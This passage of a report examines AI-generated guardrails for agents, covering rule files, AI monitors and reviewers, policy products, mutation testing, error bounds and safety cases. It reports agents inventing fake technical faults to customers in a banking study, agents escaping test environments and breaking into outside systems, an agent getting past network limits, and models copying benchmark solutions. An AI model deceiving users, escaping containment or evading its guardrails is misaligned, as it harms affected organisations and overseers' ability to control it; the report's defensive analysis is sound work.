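Yan's results are a warning about letting a model decide which rules are already covered. Yan first had a language model match rules to controls, and two security practitioners then checked a sample. The model found every real match, but only 35% of the matches it reported were real, partly because it was told to count uncertain cases as matches. A typical error involved a rule to publish a package only when making a release. Claude Code can block the publishing command or ask for approval every time, but it can't tell whether a release is under way.

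*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviews 21 proposed permission systems for agents. Eleven express their policies with some formality, but none verifies the code that enforces those policies.

AI already helps to write many of these rules. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 developers who use rule files, and 72% of them generate rules with AI and then refine them. Only about one in 20 of the people invited took part, so the true share could be quite different. Nearly half add rules only after the AI has made a mistake. Waiting for a mistake works for code formatting, but a company that does the same with its email rules may leak confidential data, such as salaries, before it has a rule to prevent it.

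They also collected 7,310 rules from 83 projects, of which 4% concerned security. Developers rarely changed the security rules, and 13 of the 21 changes were deletions. For 160 rules of all kinds that developers had added or revised, a model judged whether the project's files complied in the commits before and after the change. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. Developers may have corrected the code themselves when they changed the rule, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the rule. Even with the rule in the file, more than a quarter of the checks failed.

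## What deployed systems and incidents show

The companies that build language models now have those models write most of their code. Their published figures show that AI produces code faster than people can review it, which matters because many systems for generating guardrails rely on a person to approve the result. The figures don't show how much of the code consists of guardrails. In 2026, agents at leading AI companies also escaped test environments meant to contain them.

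### How much of AI development is automated

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code was previewed in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools. But a line count doesn't show who decided what the code should do. If an engineer asks Claude to write a check on outgoing mail, all the lines count as Claude's, even though the engineer chose the rule.

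A newer measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, tracks whether people or AI direct the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes its scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5. Anthropic's own models assigned the ratings using internal records such as Slack messages.

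OpenAI uses a different measure. In a September post on research acceleration, it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself judged that it had reached this milestone, which cannot be converted into a percentage on Anthropic's index.

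*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on what companies volunteer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is a partial exception. Researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

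Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this criticism in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. Staff estimates can't replace the redacted evidence. In an informal poll, some employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, METR had also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to assess the risks from automated research, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

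The figures all show that AI now does much of the work under human supervision, but how effective that supervision is depends on how closely people check the work.

### When code arrives faster than people can read it

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to the code, that each engineer got merged per month. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026:

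| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times the baseline. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Not all of the rise is due to AI, since developers chose when to adopt the tools and other things changed at the same time. A more cautious estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with coworkers in the same month, is that output rose by a factor of 1.46.

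The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If all these comparisons start from the same months, then for every 100 pull requests before the change there were 310 afterwards, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

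Reviews also became thinner. About half of all pull requests got a human approval with no comment, both before and after. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval may follow a careful reading, but the record doesn't show whether it did.

Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they didn't open unusually many bug fixes after merging AI-written changes. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

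The measures would be even less informative about guardrails. People complain when ordinary code fails and a button stops working, or when the office agent's mail check blocks mail to a colleague. But if the check wrongly allows mail to a lookalike domain, everything appears to work until an attacker registers that domain, so nobody has a reason to reverse the change. Complaints therefore lead people to loosen guardrails, and careful review before deployment is one of the few ways to catch a guardrail that allows too much.

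Reviewing generated rules takes time that companies are short of. VeriGuard's proofs mean little unless a person confirms that the generated constraints match the request, and Policy-as-Prompt and ActGov both have people approve the generated rules. At 20 minutes a rule, reading the 88-rule medical policy would take about 29 hours. A model can generate a new version within hours, and the reviewer must then work out which earlier conclusions still hold.

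Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck. It cites *Amdahl's law*, by which the slowest part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose a change takes four days to write and one day to review. If AI makes the writing eight times faster, the total falls from five days to a day and a half. Review now takes up two thirds of that time, so cutting it is the easiest way to go faster still.

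An internal Anthropic study from October describes the pressure on staff. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week.

The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", a group with signs of especially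 heavy automation, the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation can't explain all of the difference.

### AI reviewers and monitors

Companies have responded by having AI do more of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that only 1% of the developers studied had no experience with AI in code review. Most used AI to understand a change, and 13% to 23% let it write review comments on its own.

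At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can be merged. The company ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The result is useful because those bugs had got past skilled engineers. But the test didn't measure how many of Claude's own mistakes a Claude reviewer catches, which a company needs to know once Claude writes most of the code. The Knight and Leveson experiment gives a reason to measure this separately, since even people working independently made many of the same mistakes. Anthropic also hasn't published how many false alarms the reviewer raised in this test.

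Anthropic's September report describes a runtime monitor that checked every agent action on the company's most-used internal platform before the action took effect. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time. In August the monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000.

This shows that a company can check every action without halting work, but not whether the monitor blocks the right actions. Suppose 5,000 of the billion decisions were really forbidden. The monitor might have blocked all of them along with 16,000 harmless ones, or it might have blocked 21,000 harmless ones and missed all 5,000. The published figure would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to inspect a sample of the blocked actions and plant some forbidden ones to see how many got through.

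A second system checks for problems after the fact, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. If 1% of the flagged transcripts contained a real problem, that would be 1,000 a week, twenty times as many as people see. People therefore judge only the cases that AI has selected. That may be the only workable arrangement with 30,000 agents, but mistakes in the automated ranking can hide other mistakes from the people in charge.

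### Products that write agent rules

Amazon Web Services sells a service, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, that does what Mondl and colleagues did in their experiment. A customer describes a rule in ordinary language, such as a limit on the refunds an agent may grant, and a model translates it into Cedar. Before each tool call, a gateway that the agent does not control checks the call against the rules.

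The service checks each generated rule against the list of tools and their inputs. It also uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, or whose conditions can never be met. The customer decides which generated rules to enforce.

These checks are worth having because a solver can reliably find common mistakes, such as a rule that refers to a missing field or blocks every action. But the solver can't check a rule against what the customer meant, so someone still has to notice a mail rule that lets lookalike domains through.

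Customers can also run the rules in a mode that logs verdicts without enforcing them. This is a good way to find over-blocking, since a person can review the calls the rules would have stopped and pick out the legitimate ones. It is much less useful for finding missed violations, because a person would have to look for them among what may be thousands of allowed calls, and the log may contain no attacks at all.

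Another Amazon product, Automated Reasoning checks, applies a similar idea to what a model tells users. A customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and a model turns it into logical rules. The customer reviews the rules and tests them on sample questions. Amazon advertises "up to 99%" accuracy in verifying answers, but that is the seller's best case, and accuracy may be lower on a company's own documents. A model also has to translate each answer into logic before a solver can check it, so the product has the same weak point as VeriGuard.

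Buyers of either product need to know how often a generated rule gives the wrong verdict on cases that someone else chose. Checks for contradictions and empty rules can't measure this.

### What blocked agents tell users

When a guardrail blocks an action, the agent usually still has to tell the user something. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), researchers at JPMorgan Chase, argue in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* that agents may then invent a technical fault. They tested agents based on GPT-4o in simulated banking roles. In one, the agent had to help a customer with billing, but a fixed set of permitted steps kept it from opening the billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer.

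The researchers repeated this at nine levels of pressure, each of which added to the agent's instructions or made the conversation harder. At the lower levels, the agent could respond honestly by admitting it was an AI or referring the customer to another department, and it did so. They counted no fabrications in 420 turns at the first five levels, although at the fifth the agent mentioned "audit restrictions" that weren't in its prompt.

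At the sixth level, they removed the billing data and discouraged the agent from dropping its role, and it began to invent faults. In one test it blamed a delay in passing records on a "billing module", though its prompt described no such module. In a separate set of long sessions, it invented faults in 14 of 240 turns. At the eighth level, where the instructions also forbade it to retract earlier claims, it did so in 71 of 240. Six of the eight long sessions contained at least one fabrication.

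The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It used a single model from 2024. The instructions allowed plausible explanations from the third level, hinted at fabrication from the fourth, and included examples at the eighth, so "spontaneous" is too strong for the results. Rodríguez and colleagues also found that giving the agent the correct data didn't stop it once it had begun to invent faults, but they acknowledge that they tried each condition only once.

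The "playing dead" in the title refers to an earlier, uncontrolled test, in which an agent answered a threatening user with what looked like a program crash. Rodríguez and colleagues are sure that the agent invented the error, and the memory addresses in it do contain a letter that real ones never have. But the rest of the message matches the format that a common Python library uses when repeated requests fail. The researchers also mention that the platform's content filter blocked some of their experimental prompts, and such blocking could cause a real failure of this kind. The crash never recurred in the controlled experiments.

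Even the narrow result is useful to anyone writing guardrails. An agent may be told to stay in character, not reveal internal rules, not refer the customer elsewhere, and not open the records. Each rule can be reasonable, yet together they can leave the agent nothing true to tell the customer. A generator that writes rules one at a time could easily produce such a set, and a test that counts only forbidden actions would give the set a perfect score because the agent never opened the records. A fixed notice from the harness, such as "I can't open your billing records until you verify your identity", would avoid relying on the model's explanation. Hong and colleagues include this kind of response template in their list of checks.

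### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main safeguard that failed was isolation, which was supposed to cut the agents off from each other and from outside systems. METR published an independent investigation on 26 August.

Monitoring was also too slow. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a week after it ended. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training as a result.

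Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations it had misconfigured, and it later halted its external hacking evaluations. In September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a restriction on its network access. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Pauses like these prevent further harm while engineers work on a repair, but they provide no evidence that the repair will work.

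These incidents are consistent with the advice to run risky programs on a machine with no network connection, but they show that "no connection" is an assumption that can be wrong, like the assumption that everyone on an internal mailing list is an employee. The agents involved were there to practise hacking, and an ordinary mail assistant like the one in the office example would be much less likely to look for a way out.

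The incidents are not enough to judge whether people or AI write better safeguards. That would require knowing who or what wrote each safeguard that failed, whereas METR's investigation concerned the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It would also require knowing how many safeguards of each kind held. If AI writes 80% of a company's safeguards, for example, about eight failures in ten would involve AI-written ones even if both kinds were equally reliable.

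## What guardrail tooling would need to do

A company can set conditions for accepting a guardrail without first settling whether people or AI write better ones. The experiments and incidents so far point to eight requirements for any tool that generates or installs guardrails. These also apply to hand-written rules, but they matter more when a model writes the rules, because a person may not have thought about each line. A buyer can test most of the requirements on a copy of the office agent's mail system.

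### Every action passes the check, and errors block

The office agent can send mail without using the mail tool. If it invites an outsider to a calendar event, the calendar will email the invitation, including any text the agent put in it. Sharing a file can also trigger an email. The simplest way to close these routes is to give the mail server's password only to the gateway that runs the check, and have the server reject messages from anywhere else.

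To test this, an engineer lists every route by which text could leave the company and tries to send a forbidden message through each one. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) automates part of this work for agents that can reach the same result through several interfaces. Its test suite creates 24 faulty configurations, for example by deleting a route from the inventory or adding one that bypasses the check, and its validator rejected all 24. However, the validator only covers routes in its inventory, which a new calendar feature could make out of date, so someone still has to confirm that the inventory matches the installed system.

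The engineer should also test the monitor by crashing it, delaying its answer, sending it a garbled request and withholding information it needs. The message should stay unsent every time. Mondl and colleagues write that their harness blocks the agent's actions if the policy engine fails, but missing information can still let an action through. One of their published rules forbids writing to a medical record until the user has confirmed the patient's identity, but it applies only if the request includes session data. Without that data, the base policy allows the write unless another rule forbids it. A safer rule would allow a write only when the data shows a confirmation.

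When blocking an action is dangerous, as it is for a driving agent, the monitor needs a safe fallback action. Nobody has a general method for finding one.

### Each rule leads back to a sentence that a person approved

If every sentence of the approved policy has an identifier, a tool can require each generated rule to cite one. It can then refuse to install rules without a citation and list the sentences that no rule enforces. When the company changes a sentence, the tool can find the rules that need review.

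The Cedar pipeline comes close to this, because each of its rules is tagged with its source. Of the 29 rules that blocked something in the replay, 15 cite the written policy and 14 cite the code of the earlier tool server, so those 14 came from programmers' decisions that the policy doesn't contain. One of them is the questionable rule that permits only "stat" orders, and a reviewer could use its tag to find the code it came from.

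But a tag doesn't show that the rule and its source mean the same thing. One Cedar rule cites server code that checks whether a patient exists in the database. The replay had no database, so the rule instead checks whether the agent retrieved that patient earlier in the session. The comments explain this substitution, but someone who read only the tag would miss it.

In VeriGuard, a model writes down each decision about an ambiguous request, with a justification, and compiles a final list of requirements. The list is a record of approval only if a user, rather than a model, made those decisions. Miculicich and colleagues don't describe any links from the list to particular lines of code.

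A buyer can test traceability by picking 20 rules at random and having someone who didn't write them find the matching sentences and the people who approved them. The same person should then start from 20 sentences and find the rules.

No tool can automatically confirm that a rule means the same thing as its sentence, but a tool could make the comparison easier by showing people cases instead of code. For example, it could generate two versions of the mail check, use a solver to find an address on which they disagree, and ask the user whether the agent may write to ann@badexample.com. Many people who would overlook a missing "@" in a specification could answer that question. The method fails if both versions contain the same mistake, because the solver then finds no disagreement.

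### Tests cover permitted actions too

A quick way to judge a test suite is to run it on two useless guardrails, one that blocks everything and one that allows everything. The suite should fail both. Neither the Cedar replay nor AutoHarness's legal-move rate would have detected severe over-blocking.

Better test suites use pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact, such as the same message sent to a colleague and to an outsider with a similar address. They also report missed violations and over-blocking separately, because a single accuracy figure can hide either one. VeriGuard prompts for constraints covering both allowed and denied cases, and ActGov uses records of ordinary tasks to find rules that are too strict.

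Permitted actions are harder to test because there are so many kinds. A company can forbid outside mail in one sentence, but it can't list every legitimate message its staff will want to send next year. With ActGov's rules, for example, the agent failed most tasks in an unfamiliar benchmark. Samples of a company's past work would make good tests, but they can't cover new tasks.

### Whether strict rules get switched off

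Mondl and colleagues report from field tests that developers disable protections that block too much. This is a serious objection to strict enforcement, because a disabled guardrail gives no protection, while a looser one might still be running. They give no figures, but it is easy to imagine someone trying to turn off a mail check that blocks messages to a newly acquired firm on the day of a deadline.

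Strict rules needn't hinder agents if they fit the job and the error message explains what went wrong. The best evidence comes from Hong and colleagues, whose agents completed more tasks with guardrails than without them in every comparison.

Generated rules haven't done as well. Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on each of two benchmarks, without attacks. Task completion fell by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven of the eight comparisons and stayed the same in the other. VeriGuard raised task success under attack for three of its four models, but lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4 from 89.0%, which left less room for improvement, to 85.1%.

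The reply therefore holds for narrow agents with carefully written rules, but not yet for generated rules on varied work. Task success also doesn't measure how long employees wait for approvals or how many warnings they click through. A tool can measure friction more directly by counting overrides and disabled rules. It should also offer a less drastic option than an off switch, such as a one-week exception for one domain, with a record of who approved it.

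### The tests are tested too

A guardrail may pass every test because it is good or because the tests are weak. *Mutation testing* can show which. A program makes many copies of the guardrail, puts one deliberate fault in each, and runs the test suite on every copy. The suite catches a faulty copy, called a *mutant*, if at least one test fails. If the suite catches 34 of 40 mutants, its mutation score is 85%. The six it misses are worth studying because each reveals either a missing test or a change that doesn't affect the guardrail's behaviour.

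For the mail check, the mutants might include these:

| Deliberate fault | A test that catches it |
|---|---|
| Allow outside addresses | Mail to sara@supplier.org |
| Block company addresses | Mail to bob@example.com |
| Compare only the end of the address | Mail to ann@badexample.com |
| Check only the first recipient | Mail to Bob and then Sara |
| Ignore blind copies | Mail to Bob with a blind copy to Sara |
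| Allow the message if the address list is unreadable | A garbled address list |

The first two are standard faults in *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013), which turns permissions into prohibitions and vice versa. It also includes a fault for testing what happens when no rule applies.

Many developers look at coverage instead, the share of the code that runs during the tests. But a test can run a line without checking its result. Sion and April call coverage a weak proxy for finding faults, and cite evidence that test suites that catch more mutants also tend to catch more real faults. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage and mutation score, the share of mutants caught, for the harness code that depends on model output in ten widely used agents. In the best-tested agent, Kimi Code, the tests ran 93% of those lines but caught only 71% of the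 mutants. The average mutation score was 34%, and the lowest was under 4%.

AI can help write the missing tests. Xiong and colleagues' test generator found 122 bugs in these agents, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted. On a collection of 250 past bugs, it caught only 43, though the best rival method caught two.

The choice of mutants also matters. In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) studied eleven checks for the part of a chat program that rebuilds conversations from messages arriving late, twice or out of order. The checks passed a correct program and failed one that was full of faults. Most suites are tested no further than that. But when Xu and Tao removed only the step that discards duplicate messages, all eleven checks still passed, because the duplicates in the tests carried sequence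 numbers and another part of the program rejected them as out of order. Similarly, if the office agent's test mail server also rejected outside addresses, the mail check could be broken without any test failing.

Xu and Tao added a twelfth check, froze the suite, and had an outside reader specify ten new faults. The suite caught five. Of the five it missed, three made no difference on any test input, and two corrupted the program's internal state in ways no check could observe. With five new inputs, the suite caught all ten, though Xu and Tao don't count this as a second independent test. Ten faults are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows why the model that wrote the guardrail shouldn't be the only source of mutants.

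Mutants can also reveal faults in a verifier. *Text2NGAC* (2026), a system in which language models extract access policies, used mutants to find a previously unnoticed gap in its own verifier. The repaired verifier caught about 99% of one set of faults and roughly three quarters of another.

Tests can also be wrong, as OpenAI found in two audits of coding benchmarks in 2026. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks that both Self-Harness and the Darwin Gödel Machine used for scoring. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 16% of the full benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation because its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*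 estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Many researchers had used these benchmarks, but a company's generated tests for one guardrail will get far less scrutiny. If a test is wrong and a model keeps revising the guardrail until every test passes, the model will build the mistake into the guardrail. So when a test fails, someone has to decide whether the test or the guardrail is wrong.

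*Vacuity checks* look for rules that never apply and specifications that are trivially true. A solver can search for one request that a rule blocks and one that it does not block, and report the rule if either search fails. To test a specification, a tool can replace the check with a function that always denies. That function meets the specification "if the verdict is 'allow', every address belongs to the company", so the specification also has to state when the check must allow a message. Mutants also help, because a specification is too weak if the proof still succeeds after a harmful change to the code.

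A good tool would mark a rule as untested if it could apply but never did during testing. The Cedar pipeline has a rule for searches that return several patients, but that rule isn't in the list of rules that fired during the replay, so the experiment provides no evidence that it works.

### A small checker judges an untrusted writer

Even good tests cover only some inputs. For rules that code can state exactly, a proof can cover the rest. George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how the supplier and the recipient of a program can exchange such a proof:

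1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must not read memory outside a certain region.
2. The recipient's software derives a logical formula from the program's code and the policy. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
4. The recipient derives the formula again from the program that arrived, and a checker confirms that the proof is valid for it.

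If someone alters the program in transit, either the old proof is no longer valid for it or the altered program still obeys the policy. The recipient only has to trust the policy, the checker and the software that derives the formula, so the supplier can be a language model.

For guardrails, this means the checker should be small enough for people to examine, and the writer must not be able to change the specification. VeriGuard meets neither requirement. Its verifier, Nagini, is built on a larger verification system, and a model may revise the constraints when a proof fails. ActGov keeps its invariants fixed but relies on Z3, itself a large program, to report that no counterexample exists. Some solvers can output a proof for a smaller checker to confirm, but the ActGov paper doesn't describe this step.

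A buyer can test such a tool with bad submissions, including a correct program with another program's proof, a proof with a missing step, and a valid proof of a weakened specification. The tool should reject all of them.

The method can't help with a wrong specification. For rules that depend on a trained model's judgement, a company has to rely on measured error rates.

### Claims come with error bounds

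A clean test record always leaves room for some failures. If a guardrail fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05  ⇒  *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper bound.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound | Failures this allows per million actions |
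|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Lou and colleagues tested each AutoHarness check for 10,000 steps without an illegal move, so the upper bound on the illegal-move rate for each game would be 0.03% if the steps were independent. Yet in later matches, 3.41% of the moves in the fifteen puzzle were illegal, more than a hundred times that bound. The bound assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones, but the moves in the matches came from a different source.

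Only trials that contain a violation count toward the bound on missed violations. If 10,000 test emails include only 50 that the agent must not send, and the guardrail blocks all 50, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/50, or 6%. AgentDojo, one of ActGov's two benchmarks, has 629 attack cases, so even a perfect record would leave an upper bound of about 0.5%.

Attackers don't choose their inputs at random, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Random addresses would almost never include a lookalike domain, but an attacker would try one early. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.03% chance of success, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After one success, the attacker can repeat whatever worked.

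A tool meets this requirement if its reports state how many trials it ran, how it chose them, how many involved forbidden actions and what upper bound follows. It should separately report results against people or programs that adapt their attacks, because no formula turns a failed search by one group of attackers into a bound on what another group could find.

### The agent cannot edit its guardrail, and changes trigger new checks

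The guardrail should run under a separate account whose files the agent has no permission to change. That stops direct edits, but a programming agent can still propose a change to the guardrail's code, and a hurried reviewer might approve it. At companies where AI writes most of the code, changes to guardrails therefore need their own approval process.

Evidence about a guardrail also goes out of date when the system around it changes. *AgentAssay* (2026) points out that an agent's "source code" includes its prompts, tool settings, choice of model and context window (the text the model can take in at once). A tool can record a fingerprint of each component when it approves a guardrail, and block the agent from starting if any fingerprint has changed. Engineers can test this by changing one component at a time in a copy of the system, and by trying to edit the guardrail from the agent's account.

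Which checks have to be repeated depends on what changed. If the company switches to a new language model, the proof about the address check still holds because the check's code hasn't changed. But the company has to remeasure how often any model-based judge is wrong and how much the guardrail over-blocks, since the new model will make different requests. A new tool may open another route for sending mail. Some changes happen outside the software, such as someone adding a client to an internal mailing list, and no fingerprint would detect them.

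Updates to the rules need special care because they can loosen restrictions without anyone noticing. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) lists this among the faults that tests should catch. According to Zhang and colleagues, a system called Progent uses a solver to determine whether each update narrows or widens the set of permitted tool calls. A company could require a person to approve every update that widens the set, and could test updates that narrow it for over-blocking.

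Part of the remaining problem is the cost of hiring skilled people to attack a system. Their work also takes time, and some companies change their agents every week. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not learn of every update.

### The evidence forms a safety case

The evidence for a guardrail may end up scattered over proofs, test reports and assumptions, with nobody responsible for checking that they fit together. A *safety case* brings them into one argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. A safety case usually starts from one main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. For the office agent, the main claim might be that no mail from the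 agent reaches an outsider:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All mail passes the check | Attempts to send by every listed route | The list is missing a route |
| The check allows only company addresses | A proof | The specification is wrong |
| Company addresses lead only to employees | A weekly comparison of mailing lists with the staff directory | Someone adds an outsider between comparisons |
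| The tests would catch a broken check | The mutation score | One model chose both the tests and the mutants |

The last column is the most useful to a reviewer. Anyone who knows about the "partners" list, for example, could dispute the third row without reading any code.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, and to deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training continues. After a pause like the one that month, a safety case would explain why the company was confident enough to resume, so that critics could dispute specific claims or evidence.

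Language models can also easily produce long, well-written arguments that can persuade people of something false. The pieces of evidence may share a hidden weakness. A company can test its reviewers by planting a gap in the argument, such as a missing route, and measuring how often the reviewers find it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this kind of test for research papers.

### How four systems compare

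The four systems are research prototypes with narrower aims, so an omission doesn't mean the research was bad. In the table, "shown" means the paper's experiments include the feature, "claimed" means the paper states or assumes it without testing it, and "omitted" means the paper doesn't describe it. All four papers omit mutation testing and error bounds, although these are among the easiest requirements to meet. Mutation testing mostly takes computing time, and the bound for a clean record takes one division.

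| Requirement | VeriGuard | Cedar pipeline | ActGov | AutoHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action passes the check | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Errors block by default | Omitted | Claimed | Omitted | Omitted |
| Rules trace to approved sentences | Omitted; records decisions without links to code | Shown for sources, not for approval | Shown for approval, not for sources | Omitted |
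| Tests cover permitted actions | Shown | Omitted | Shown | Omitted |
| Mutation testing | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| Vacuity checks | Omitted | Shown | Omitted; checks for contradictions | Omitted |
| A trusted checker judges the writer's work | Shown, but a model can revise the constraints | Shown for form, not for meaning | Shown for fixed invariants | Shown, with the game engine as judge |
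| Error bounds | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted; gives the number of steps |
| The agent cannot edit the guardrail | Omitted | Claimed | Claimed | Omitted |
| Changes trigger new checks | Omitted | Claimed for changes in request format | Shown for rule updates | Omitted |
| Safety case | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
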